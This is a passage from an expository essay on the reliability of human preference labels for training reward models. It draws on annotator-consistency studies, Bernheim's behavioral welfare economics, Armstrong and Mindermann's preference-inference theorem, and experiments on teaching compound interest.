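Annotators with ratios below the median rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm score was −0.65. The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. In its appendix, however, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) change when only the consistent annotators are kept, and 11 (7.3%) change when only the inconsistent ones are kept. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them.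 If so, keeping only the consistent annotators would flip 11.3% of verdicts.

Some majority verdicts would change even if a developer removed annotators at random, because Li and colleagues deliberately favored borderline requests, on which a few votes can decide the outcome.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. The ratio could produce part of this link between inconsistency and lower harm scores, because it counts every difference between scores on one theme as inconsistency, even though PluriHarms contains both mild and severe requests on the same theme. An annotator who gives 20 to a question about how schools store grades and 90 to a request for a particular pupil's records makes a sensible distinction, but it raises her ratio. If she gave both requests 90, her ratio would fall and her average harm score would rise.

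The upper limit of the scale can have the same effect. Suppose two annotators rate five requests about fraud and five about other topics. The strict annotator would give every request 40 points more than the lenient one does, but she can't go above 100.

| Annotator | Fraud scores | Other scores | Average | Ratio for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 50 | 0.38 |
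| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 84 | 0.06 |

The two annotators see the same differences between the requests, yet the strict one appears about six times as consistent. The team divides by each person's random variance to correct for differences in how people use the scale, but this fails here because the upper limit compresses only the fraud scores. The lower limit similarly compresses the scores of annotators who rate almost everything near zero, so the net effect in PluriHarms depends on where most scores fall. A developer could test for this effect by recalculating the ratio on themes where even strict annotators score near the middle.

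Even if the link holds up in such a test, it won't show that the harsher verdicts are better. Consistent annotators may differ from the rest in their values as well as their reliability, and filtering for consistency would then change whose values the reward model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Repeating comparisons after a delay

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so repeated comparisons are more direct evidence of annotator consistency than ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them repeated the task after three days and favored the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

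If nobody switched to "about the same", one would expect that rate from people who each make their usual choice 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The phone-contract example assumed the same 20% rate of random slips. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time if each slipped that often. The OpenAI contractors described earlier agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The comparison is loose because they did a different task and had passed a screening test, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators could come from inconsistency in each annotator's own choices.

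Participants who had first called an answer "much better" favored it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. Judging by the percentages, there were only 46 strong preferences and 29 weak ones, so chance could account for the difference. But the difference fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts less consistent choices between answers of similar quality. Keeping only strong preferences therefore probably removes many honest close calls along with the mistakes.

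The sample is also too small to say which of the ten participants were reliable, because each repeated only seven or eight comparisons on average. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator for that purpose.

Judgments were much steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, they rated some of the pairs again with the order reversed, and every second rating was within one point of the first. Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than quality, since the annotator doesn't have to weigh one answer's strengths against the other's. A one-point change would also matter more on a preference scale, where it can turn "slightly better" into a tie. Neither study isolates how often swapping two answers flips a preference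 label, because the similarity study combined the swap with a delay.

### Annotators who are consistent but answer a different question

Annotators in the similarity study were consistent in their own judgments but often disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each annotator may have had a stable but different idea of what makes two answers similar in meaning.

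An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when labeling preferences passes every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues note that others may take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "actionable". Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

Suppose a user writes that she has just lost her job. Answer A lists the benefits she can claim, and answer B offers comfort. Most annotators (60%) take "helpful" to mean "informative" and always choose A, while the other 40% take it to mean "supportive" and always choose B. Every annotator is perfectly consistent, so a consistency filter keeps all the labels, and the reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer meant "supportive", most of the labels are based on the wrong criterion and the reward model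 ranks the wrong answer first.

To detect this, a developer can compare groups of annotators who rate most items alike and look for items on which they diverge. This method is called differential item functioning analysis and comes from educational and psychological testing. Developers can also interview annotators about what they took the question to mean, or replace "helpful" with narrower terms such as "accurate" and "complete". If every annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative", comparing groups won't reveal the problem, and the developer will learn of it only by asking them.

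## When a choice does not show what is good for the chooser

A developer can't tell from an annotator's other labels alone whether she understood the two answers she compared. Economists have a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy leaves those people better off. In 2016 the economist Douglas Bernheim proposed deferring to a person's choice unless there is evidence that she misunderstood her options. He designed this rule for people making decisions about their own lives. Paid annotators judge answers for strangers, so developers have less reason to defer to them, but just as much reason to check what they understood.

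### Judgments about ends and means

Standard welfare economics, as Bernheim describes it, assumes that each person is the best judge of her own well-being, that her judgments follow stable and coherent preferences, and that she chooses what she thinks will benefit her. Under these assumptions, an economist who wants to find out whether a woman called Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich only needs to know which she would choose.

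He gives two reasons for treating people as the best judges of what is good for them. A person's life is her own, so her view of it should come first. She also has direct access to how she feels, while everyone else has to guess.

Behavioral economists have shown that people often decide badly, which seems to undermine this premise. Bernheim responds by distinguishing direct judgments, which concern things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the means of getting them. Suppose Norma is choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. Her direct judgment about the fruit is sound, but her indirect judgment about which box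 to take is mistaken.

Bernheim accepts that if fruit is also only a means to pleasure or a full stomach, then every choice between goods is indirect, and that people can misjudge how a food will make them feel. But Norma has eaten enough apples and pears to know what each is like, so we can still trust her choice between open boxes.

People can't easily see the consequences of many chatbot answers when choosing between them. Someone who asks how to leave a phone contract cares about her bill and her credit record, and she may not know how each answer would affect them. Someone choosing between two poems to read for pleasure can judge them more directly, because she wants only the enjoyment of reading them.

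Bernheim argues that economic research has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she should prefer pears merely disagrees with her about what makes a good life. A critic might reply that nearly all the choices we observe are indirect and that human reasoning is too poor for us to trust any of them. Bernheim answers that research has found problems only in limited areas. That may be true of everyday purchases, but it is less reassuring about choices between long technical answers on subjects the reader doesn't know.

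He abandons the premise that people have stable, coherent preferences. In his view, people weigh the different parts of their experience when they have to choose, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options, and the weights can depend on what they happen to be thinking about. He keeps the other two premises in a revised form. The first is that people are the best judges of their own well-being when they judge ends directly or judge means with a correct understanding. The second is that people try to choose what they judge best for themselves.

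### What makes a choice a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. But they also infer those preferences from the person's choices, excluding the mistaken ones, so the definition is circular. A developer could make the same error by discarding every label for answer B on the grounds that people really prefer A, then citing the remaining labels as proof that they do.

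Bernheim's definition has two conditions. First, the person's understanding of the options and their outcomes conflicts with the information available to her. He calls this characterization failure, and a choice based on it is a misunderstood choice. Second, she would have chosen a different available option in a setting without this failure.

An economist can check either condition without knowing the chooser's true preferences. He can ask Norma what she thinks is in the yellow box and compare her answer with what is there. He can then let her look inside both boxes and choose again. If she takes the red box this time, her first choice was a mistake.

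The second condition is necessary because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma liked pears more than apples, she would take the yellow box again after looking, and her first choice would reliably show what she wants even though she misremembered the contents.

The economist only needs to know that the chooser forgot about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, not why she forgot or exactly what she believed. This makes the rule easier to apply than methods that require a complete model of how a person decides.

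A more serious example comes from Bernheim's earlier work with Antonio Rangel. American visitors to the United Kingdom are sometimes hurt or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Almost anyone would call this a mistake, but Bernheim wants grounds for calling it one that don't depend on the observer finding it stupid. A pedestrian might say afterwards that he thought it was safe to cross. He looked only one way, which fits what psychologists know about habit, and he stays on the kerb when he looks both ways and sees a bus. Together these facts show that he misunderstood his situation and would have chosen differently if he had understood it.

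Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was mistaken, because relying on it favors the person's later view over her earlier one without a reason. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified what she misunderstood.

The definition also works when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose Norma would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. Nobody can measure her true chance of passing, but she remembers passing 70% of her science tests over the last three years when she passed 90%. After a reminder, she would pay $80. If further questions reveal no other errors, Bernheim excludes the $60 choice and treats the $80 choice as welfare-relevant, meaning that it merits deference as evidence of what is good for her. The result is provisional,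 since another question might uncover another forgotten fact.

By Bernheim's standard, whether someone has misunderstood an option depends on the information available to them. In the phone-contract example, an annotator who picks answer B has misunderstood it if she missed the answer's mention of damage to the customer's credit record, or if she knows that missed payments cause such damage but didn't think of it. If she never knew and couldn't have found out, her picture of B doesn't conflict with any information she had. The label is just as bad for the reward model, but a developer would need a different reason to drop it, such as evidence that she lacked the knowledge for the task.

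### Why a changed choice is not enough

A person whose choice changes when the same options are presented differently has not necessarily made a mistake either time. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students put a value on a coffee mug. Students who had been given the mug and were asked at what price they would sell it had a median valuation of $7.12. The median was $3.12 for students who chose between receiving the mug and receiving money, although both groups could go home with exactly the same things.

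Such a large gap is hard to justify, but the experiment does not show which figure is wrong. The students all knew what a mug was. The usual explanation is that one group thought about losing the mug and the other about gaining it, and people give more weight to losses than to gains.

Bernheim expects this sort of variation because he thinks people can have many separate feelings at once without any overall sense of how well they are doing. Someone might be worried about money, pleased about work and irritated by a mosquito bite. If a question draws her attention to one of these, it will count for more in her answer. Anyone who wants to exclude a choice therefore has to show that the frame caused a misunderstanding, not just that it changed the choice.

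He applies this standard to a study of sales tax by Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009). They found that people bought less when price tags included the tax than when the store added it at the register. They treat the purchases under tax-inclusive prices as the better guide to what shoppers want, because they think price tags without the tax led people to neglect it.

This seems reasonable, since a price that includes tax is easier to understand. Bernheim agrees that if shoppers have a single set of preferences, at least one of two conflicting choices must be an error, and the obvious one to suspect is the choice made without the full price on display. But he sees no reason to assume a single set of preferences. A tag that mentions tax might make shoppers think about paying the government, which they may dislike more than paying the store. In that case they understood the price both times but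 gave weight to different things.

In the study's own survey, shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax, which makes the simplest defense of the study's conclusion harder to make. Bernheim says the conclusion could still be right if shoppers think of the tax only when the price tag includes it, but that this would need evidence.

Knowing about the tax does not rule out a misunderstanding, since the American pedestrian also knows the relevant fact and fails to bring it to mind. The evidence of a misunderstanding is stronger for the pedestrian, because we can see the pedestrian looking the wrong way, while nobody has shown what the shoppers were thinking when they put the goods in their baskets.

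A developer might find that an annotator prefers whichever of two answers appears first. If a log shows that she never scrolled down to the second answer, she chose without knowing what it contained. If she read both carefully and can describe them accurately, the order may only have swayed a close decision. The labels are the same in both cases, but under Bernheim's approach, only the first case justifies excluding them.

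### Why choices alone cannot settle the matter

Collecting enough choices and fitting a good model to them does not always let us avoid these questions, even when the model predicts perfectly. Bernheim shows why with an example in which people ignore any option whose score on one measure, u, falls below a threshold. From the rest, they choose the option with the highest score on another measure, s. Suppose an annotator chooses this way among three answers, and the threshold for u is 4.

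| Answer | u | s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

She picks B, because C falls below the threshold and B has a higher s than A. One economist thinks u measures how good an answer is for her and s measures how eye-catching it is. On this reading, she chose the more eye-catching of the two answers that were good enough, but A would have been best for her. Another thinks u measures how noticeable an answer is and s measures how good it is for her. On this reading, she chose the better of the two answers she noticed, but C would have been best. A third thinks u and s both measure things she wants and struggles to reconcile.

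All three predict the same choice from every set of answers, so more labels can't settle the dispute. Asking people how satisfied they are might help if satisfaction tracked only one of the two measures, but Bernheim expects it to track both, because attractive options also tend to be noticeable. Evidence about what the annotator read would be more useful, because if she never looked at C, the fact that she didn't choose it is weak evidence about its quality.

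Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, R, which scores each possible action in each situation by how much she values it, and a planner, p, which turns those scores into behavior. All her biases and reasoning errors belong to the planner. An observer sees only the behavior that results:

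behavior = p(R)

A planner maps a reward function to behavior. For any reward function and any behavior, some planner maps one to the other, such as the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behavior. So without assumptions about how people reason, their behavior is compatible with their wanting anything.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They then show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

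- The person values nothing and just happens to behave as she does.
- She values exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake.
- She values the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst action.

These explanations are short because they add almost nothing to a description of the behavior itself, which any explanation has to reproduce. A sensible explanation needs more detail, such as how strongly a particular bias affects a particular person, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, but they don't prove this. They do show that any sensible explanation has a rival in which the person wants the reverse and reasons in reverse. The rival takes only a few more symbols to describe, so judging by length makes the two about equally plausible.

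The formula used to train reward models has the same mirror image. Suppose we add a number k for how an annotator's choices respond to the true difference in quality, d:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × d))

She picks A 88% of the time if k is 1 and A is better by 2, and also if k is −1 and A is worse by 2. Developers assume that k is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better. This assumption is sensible, but no number of labels could confirm it, because both explanations predict the same labels. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behavior perfectly, so the ambiguity does not come from a shortage of data.

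They conclude that any method of inferring what people want needs normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as reasoning well, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally.

Bernheim's rule relies on such assumptions too. His premise that people try to benefit themselves rules out the annotator who always aims for the worse answer. Asking Norma what is in the box helps only if we assume that she reports what she believes. The theorem means that a developer cannot justify these assumptions from preference labels alone, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

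Choices can also fail to reveal something that matters to the chooser. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes a man who splits a cash prize equally with a partner because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, since he would have the money without the guilt. Letting him hand the decision to someone who would give him everything does not reveal this, because he would still be responsible for the result.

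### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to methods they call preference purification, which treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. According to the paper, this pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who use these methods have psychological explanations for the errors, but none for how the inner agent comes to have consistent preferences.

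The paper's main example is a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. An imagined SuperReasoner shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has perfect reasoning, memory and self-control. He knows exactly what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. These facts may still not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking whichever food is at the front. So removing all of Joe's errors might not reveal a single underlying preference.

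Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistaken, such as paying more than necessary for energy when companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs. That is a mistake because everyone can agree that a lower price is better, whereas there is no such objective ranking of cake and fruit.

The objection largely doesn't apply to Bernheim, because he agrees with its central point. He regards true preferences as a fiction that may be useful in a model but shouldn't be taken literally. If Joe understands both foods and still chooses by their position on the counter, Bernheim would respect both choices and accept that neither food is clearly better for Joe. Infante and colleagues liken an earlier version of this approach, by Bernheim and Rangel, to purification because it removes choices made with impaired attention or reasoning. They also find its tolerance of ambiguity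 rather unhelpful. Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that the approach can withstand Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its normative foundations.

The objection is stronger against a developer who wants to discard choices that show a lack of willpower. The smart pantry's user keeps taking Doritos and knows what they are, so his choice counts under Bernheim's rule. If he would also choose to keep them out of the house, that choice counts too, and the two conflict. To decide that only the second choice shows what he really wants, the developer would have to assume something like an inner rational agent.

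Bernheim treats addiction as an exception, but he supports this with evidence of a misunderstanding, which is that addictive substances cause a brain system to exaggerate how strongly certain cues predict a reward. He is much less willing to accept a distortion that nobody could remove. If an economist claimed that Norman, who never orders salad, secretly prefers it but habit always keeps him from ordering it, Bernheim would want to see some setting in which Norman chose the salad.

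Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, point out that the theorist decides which features of a choice count as part of the frame, and may disagree with the chooser. In their example, a voter responds to a candidate's visibility on social media, which the theorist classifies as irrelevant to how good the candidate is for the voter. A developer makes a similar decision when she treats the length of an answer as part of the frame. An answer's position on the screen is easy to classify as part of the frame, but length is harder, because an annotator who prefers the shorter of two answers may reasonably value the reader's time. Bernheim suggests asking people what they care about, which is easier than asking them how much they care.

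### Annotators judge answers for other people

Bernheim's two reasons for deferring to people both concern their own lives. When a contractor labels answers to a customer's question, the customer has to live with the advice, and the contractor has no special access to what the customer feels or wants. The contractor is also following the developer's instructions, so her label may reflect what she thinks the developer wants.

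Even if people choose what benefits them, an annotator's choice may not show which answer is better. An annotator who always clicks on the first answer so that she can finish early may understand her situation well. Her choice deserves respect as a decision about her own afternoon, but it gives the developer no information about phone contracts. The table shows how the two questions can have different answers when an annotator prefers the answer that recommends stopping the payments.

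| Why she picked answer B | Her own mistake? | Evidence about an informed customer |
|---|---|---|
| She missed the warning about credit records and would otherwise have picked A | Yes | Misleading |
| She clicked without reading, to save time | No | None |
| She understood B but personally cares little about credit | No | Weak, unless the customer is like her |
| She understood B, and the customer had said that credit didn't matter | No | Good |

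A check for misunderstood answers would catch only the first problem. The developer would have to monitor effort to catch the second and know something about the customer to catch the third.

Bernheim's discussion of happiness surveys suggests a better way to think about annotators. He argues that economists should defer to a person's judgment only if the person made it for the same purpose the economists have. Economists advising a government want to select what is best for people, as do people choosing for themselves. But someone answering a survey is choosing words, and may choose them to look good or to finish with little effort.

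In pilot surveys that he ran with Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although such ratings were common when people described the past. In another comparison, one group predicted how happy they would feel after an unpleasant event, and another predicted how happy they would say they were. The second group gave higher ratings, as if people knew that they tend to hide their sadness.

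Preference labels resemble survey answers more than purchases, since the annotator clicks a button and someone else receives the advice. Bernheim wants economists to keep survey answers and use them to predict what people would choose if they understood the consequences. Developers can likewise keep a label because it helps predict what an informed user would choose, not because the annotator's judgment has any authority over the user's life.

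On this view, the developer needs less evidence to drop a label than an economist needs to overrule Norma about her own fruit, because dropping a label doesn't override anyone's decision about her own life. It may be enough that the annotator probably misunderstood the answer and that the misunderstanding probably changed her choice. But a low standard makes it easier for a developer to discard labels just because he dislikes them, and the reward model would then learn his opinions, presented as human preferences. He can reduce this risk by stating, for each kind of label he drops, which fact the annotators got wrong.

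Some labelers are closer to Bernheim's choosers. PRISM's participants, for example, rated answers in their own conversations. Someone who asks about her own phone contract and picks the answer she will follow has an even greater stake. The original reasons for deference apply fully to her, although she can still misunderstand the answer.

### A user who prefers a flattering answer

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a short story she has written. Answer A points out that the ending contradicts an earlier scene, but she prefers answer B, which calls the story wonderful.

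She may know that B is flattery and choose it because she has had a bad week and wants cheering up. In that case she is expressing a taste. Infante and colleagues say something similar about a two-year-old who wants more chocolate than his parents think is good for him. The parents may be right to refuse, but the child is not mistaken, because he wants an experience that really is pleasant.

She may instead have taken B as an honest opinion and be about to send the story to a magazine. Then she is like Norma with the yellow box. She thinks B assesses her story, but it contains praise that the chatbot would have given to any story. She has information that could correct her belief, because answer A describes the contradiction and she can check it against her own text. If both answers had been flattering, she might have had no way to know she was wrong.

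To tell these cases apart, a developer could explain that B would have praised any draft and ask her to choose again. The explanation must inform her without steering her. Bernheim sets the same requirement for a financial adviser who helps Norman decide how much to save for retirement. Left alone, Norman saves nothing, but advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would persuade him to save 10% of his income. After the adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, Norman chooses 8%. Bernheim counts only this last choice, because Norman didn't understand what he was choosing in the other two settings.

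Suppose 1,000 users compare A and B, and 600 prefer B, the flattering one. After a neutral explanation, 250 of those 600 switch to A. A reward model trained on all the original labels scores A 0.41 lower than B. If the developer drops the 250 mistaken labels, 400 of the remaining 750 favor A, and the model scores A 0.13 higher than B. If he dropped all 600 because he assumed that nobody could really want flattery, he would also discard the judgments of 350 people who knew what they were choosing.

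The second choice is not perfect evidence either. Bernheim notes that people like to give answers that reflect well on their character, and some can convince themselves that those answers are true. A user who enjoys flattery may switch to A because she is embarrassed to admit it.

The problem is harder if she enjoys the praise only while she believes it. The explanation then destroys the pleasure, so her second choice is about a different experience. If she switches to A, the developer learns that she doesn't want praise she knows to be empty, but not whether she was better off believing it. Like the man who would be happier if someone else gave him the whole prize, she may benefit from something she could never knowingly choose. Bernheim's rule favors the informed choice and treats the first one as a mistake, but she might say that she would rather not have been told. A developer could ask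 her in advance whether she wants encouragement even when her work is weak, but knowing that she had asked for it might also spoil the praise.

A preference for B is harder to attribute to the annotator's own taste, because the praise is for someone else's story. Either the annotator is guessing that the writer wants encouragement, or they have mistaken the praise for a good assessment. The prompt can help show which is more likely. If the writer says she has just finished her first story, an annotator could reasonably choose B. If she asks whether the story is ready to send to a magazine, an annotator who chooses B has probably misunderstood either the question or the answer.

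## Testing whether people understand what they are choosing

A researcher can test whether someone understands an option by describing it to her twice, once in the usual way and once with its consequences spelled out, and checking whether she values it equally both times. Ambuehl and colleagues designed such a test for financial decisions. The test suits these decisions well because their consequences are amounts of money on known dates, which are easy to describe clearly. The consequences of following a chatbot's answer are harder to state, and studies of how people judge such answers have used other evidence, such as whether people change their ratings once they see how the advice turned out.

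### Two descriptions of one investment

The complex description of the investment mentioned earlier is $10 at 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the clear one is $24 in 15 days. With compounding, each day's interest also earns interest, so $10 grows to 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or $23.97. Someone who forgets this will add 60 cents a day and expect only $19.

Let p be the most a person would pay today for the investment under the complex description, and q the most she would pay under the clear one. Neither has to be close to $24, because she may care less about money she has to wait for. If a dollar in 15 days is worth 80 cents to her now, q is $19.20. If she understands compounding, p is almost the same, but if she expects only $19, p is $15.20.

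An economist who knew only that an investor would pay $15.20 couldn't tell whether the investor was bad at compound interest or just impatient. Someone who understood the investment perfectly but valued a dollar in 15 days at 63 cents would also pay about $15.20. With the clear description, the impatient investor would still pay about the same, but the one who forgot about compounding would pay $4 more. The method therefore doesn't require the economist to decide how patient people ought to be.

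### What a misjudged value costs

If the clear description shows what the investment is really worth to her, that value is $19.20. Whether her mistake costs her money depends on the price she is offered it at.

| Price | Choice under complex description | Choice under clear description | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | Buy | Buy | $0 |
| $16 | Refuse | Buy | $3.20 |
| $18 | Refuse | Buy | $1.20 |
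| $20 | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |

She loses only when the price lies between p and q. The loss is the difference between the price and q, so it is greatest when the price is just above p, where she turns down an investment worth almost $4 more than it costs. If she overestimated the investment instead, she would lose by paying too much, and the worst price would be just below p. In both cases

largest loss = |q − p|

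To get the expected loss, suppose that every price in a range of width R is equally likely and that the range includes both p and q. The chance that the price falls between them is |q − p| / R. When it does, the loss is anywhere from zero to |q − p|, with an average of half that. Multiplying the two gives

expected loss = (q − p)² / 2R

With prices from $0 to $24, she has a one in six chance of facing a price at which she makes a mistake. The average mistake costs her $2, so her expected loss is 33 cents. If the gap between p and q doubled, the expected loss would quadruple, because twice as many prices would cause a mistake and the average mistake would cost twice as much.

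Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, prove that both formulas hold approximately under more general conditions, as long as the gap is small. For example, prices don't have to be equally likely, because most smooth distributions are nearly flat over a narrow range. They prefer the formula for the largest loss because it doesn't require knowing which prices people will face and is less affected by a few extreme answers.

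A misunderstanding can also be harmless in preference labeling, even though the answers have no prices. An annotator who misses a small error in an answer, and so slightly overrates it, will still pick the better answer if the two differ greatly in quality, but the same misunderstanding can decide her choice if they are close.

### Other reasons for a gap

Someone can understand the investment and still show a gap between p and q. For example, a person whose religion forbids earning interest might refuse the investment under the complex description but happily accept a plain payment of $24. She understands both descriptions, so an economist who set aside her first choice would be discarding a sincere objection. The change in wording reminds her of something she cares about, as with the sales tax on price tags.

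A comprehension test can show whether she has the facts wrong. If the researcher asks what the investment will pay and she answers "$19", she misunderstands it. If she answers "about $24" but still values it far below the plain payment, she must have another reason. The test isn't enough by itself, because someone can know how compound interest works and fail to think of it when choosing, just as an American pedestrian in Britain can know which way traffic runs and still look the wrong way. The gap between her valuations of the investment and the plain payment indicates whether a misunderstanding affects what she chooses. Bernheim requires evidence of both the misunderstanding and its effect before calling a choice a mistake.

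Random variation can also produce a gap. Suppose someone understands both descriptions, but each valuation she gives is $2 too high or $2 too low, with equal probability. Her two answers will differ by $4 half the time and match otherwise, so her average gap is $2. A researcher can estimate the gap due to random variation by presenting the clear description twice and measuring how far the two answers differ. The same check for preference labels compares how often annotators change their choice when the description changes with how often they change it when they see the same description twice.

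Even with the clear description, people may wrongly doubt that the researchers will pay, or give the future less weight than they would on reflection. Ambuehl and colleagues show that such errors often leave the comparison usable because they reduce p and q in the same proportion. If someone believes there is a 10% chance she won't be paid, and gives the future only 80% of the weight she should, both valuations are 72% of what they would otherwise be. A measured gap of $4 would be $5.56 without these errors. A researcher who doesn't know about the errors will get the size of the loss wrong, but can still tell which of two lessons on compound interest reduces it more for that person.

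This is less certain for averages across many people. The people who misunderstand compound interest most may also be the most distrustful, which would make their gaps look smaller than they should. Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that biases tend to occur together, but argue that the ranking of two lessons will usually stay the same.

Two mistakes can partly cancel out. For example, people who eat too much may eat even more if they learn that their food has fewer calories than they thought. Ambuehl and colleagues would still correct the mistake about calories and deal with the overeating separately. They compare this to building a satellite launcher, where the propulsion team assumes that the guidance team will do its job properly. This makes sense if someone eventually fixes the other mistake, but until then, correcting only one can lead to worse choices.

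### Teaching people about compound interest

Ambuehl and colleagues used the method to test whether lessons on compound interest improve people's decisions. Their 2021 working paper describes two online experiments with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The first, in 2014, had 504 participants, and the second, in 2018, had 401.

In 2014, one group watched a video on compound interest based on a popular investment guide, and a control group watched one on index funds. In 2018, the researchers divided the compound interest video into three parts and added six practice questions. Participants who got a question wrong received automatic feedback. If they had calculated simple interest, the feedback identified that as the likely error. The control group's lesson was on spreading investments and also included practice questions.

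Participants then valued ten future payments under both descriptions. One was $20 in 36 days, which the complex description presented as $10 invested at 2% a day. For each payment, they chose between receiving it and receiving various amounts immediately, which measured their valuation to within 20 cents. They did not know that the descriptions came in equivalent pairs. Finally, they took a test that included five questions on compound interest. The researchers paid each person according to either one randomly selected decision or the test.

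The analysis leaves out people who switched back and forth within a list of amounts, because someone with a definite valuation would switch only once. This left 465 participants in the first experiment and 348 in the second. Of the 465, 215 were in the two groups described so far. The table gives average valuations in cents per dollar of future payment. The last column averages the size of each person's gaps, regardless of which description they valued more.

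| Group | Test answers correct | Complex description | Clear description | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, control | 39% | 59 | 72 | 24 |
| 2014, video | 68% | 73 | 73 | 23 |
| 2018, control | 37% | 60 | 73 | 26 |
| 2018, video and practice | 69% | 75 | 80 | 19 |

The two lessons seem to have worked equally well, judging by test scores and by valuations under the complex description. Those valuations rose by about 15 cents in both experiments, as one would hope if people had been underestimating compound interest. But the video alone had no clear effect on the average gap, while the video with practice and feedback reduced it by 28%.

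A group's average valuations can suggest perfect understanding even when its members make errors. In the 2014 video group, the averages under the two descriptions were almost identical, but members were still off by 23 cents on average. In the control group, about 60% of valuations were too low under the complex description, and the rest were accurate or too high. The video raised valuations of both kinds, which helped people who would otherwise have undervalued the investments and harmed the rest. The lesson with practice raised only the valuations that would have been too low.

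A developer could be misled in the same way by looking only at the share of votes for each answer. Suppose answer A gets 60 of 100 annotators' votes with either description. That total could stay the same even if 40 people changed their choice, 20 from A to B and 20 from B to A. To detect this, the developer needs the same people to judge the answers with both descriptions.

Two other groups in the 2014 experiment help explain why the video failed. One saw only the factual material, including the rule of 72, a way to estimate how many periods an investment takes to double by dividing 72 by the percentage interest rate. The other saw the basic explanation of compound interest and the encouragement, such as stories of small sums that grew into fortunes and a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compounding.

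People who saw the factual version answered 3.2 of the five questions correctly, compared with 2.0 in the control group, but valued the complex investments at only 63 cents. Those who saw the encouraging version answered 2.5 correctly and valued the investments at 78 cents. It seems people learned facts from the full video but didn't use them, and that it changed their choices by making compound interest sound impressive.

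The encouraging version also had the smallest average gap of the four groups in 2014, at 20 cents. A small gap doesn't necessarily show understanding, because enthusiasm can move low valuations closer to the right figure even if people still can't calculate it. They may make better decisions as a result, but a developer who wants to know whether annotators understand an answer also needs to test them on it.

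The 2018 lesson raised valuations under the clear description too, perhaps by making people think harder about the future. Ambuehl and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each gap by the valuation under the clear description. The lesson still lowers the average adjusted gap from 38% to 25%, so the improvement isn't just a result of people valuing all future payments more.

The case for practice rests on comparing two experiments run four years apart. Participants in 2014 were about five years younger on average and had lower incomes than those in the other experiment. The researchers compared each lesson with its own control group, and when they combined the data, they also attributed the difference in results to the lessons. The published version, *Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022), likewise concludes that the conventional measures make two lessons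 look equally beneficial when only one reduces the average severity of errors.

Larger sums may not make people much more careful. Ambuehl and colleagues cite experiments in which stakes of a month's wages or more did little to reduce reasoning errors. They also cite a survey at the University of Southern California, where 58% of staff had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and how to invest it. If the same is true of annotators, paying them more for each label won't make them understand the answers better.

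### Letting people revise their choices

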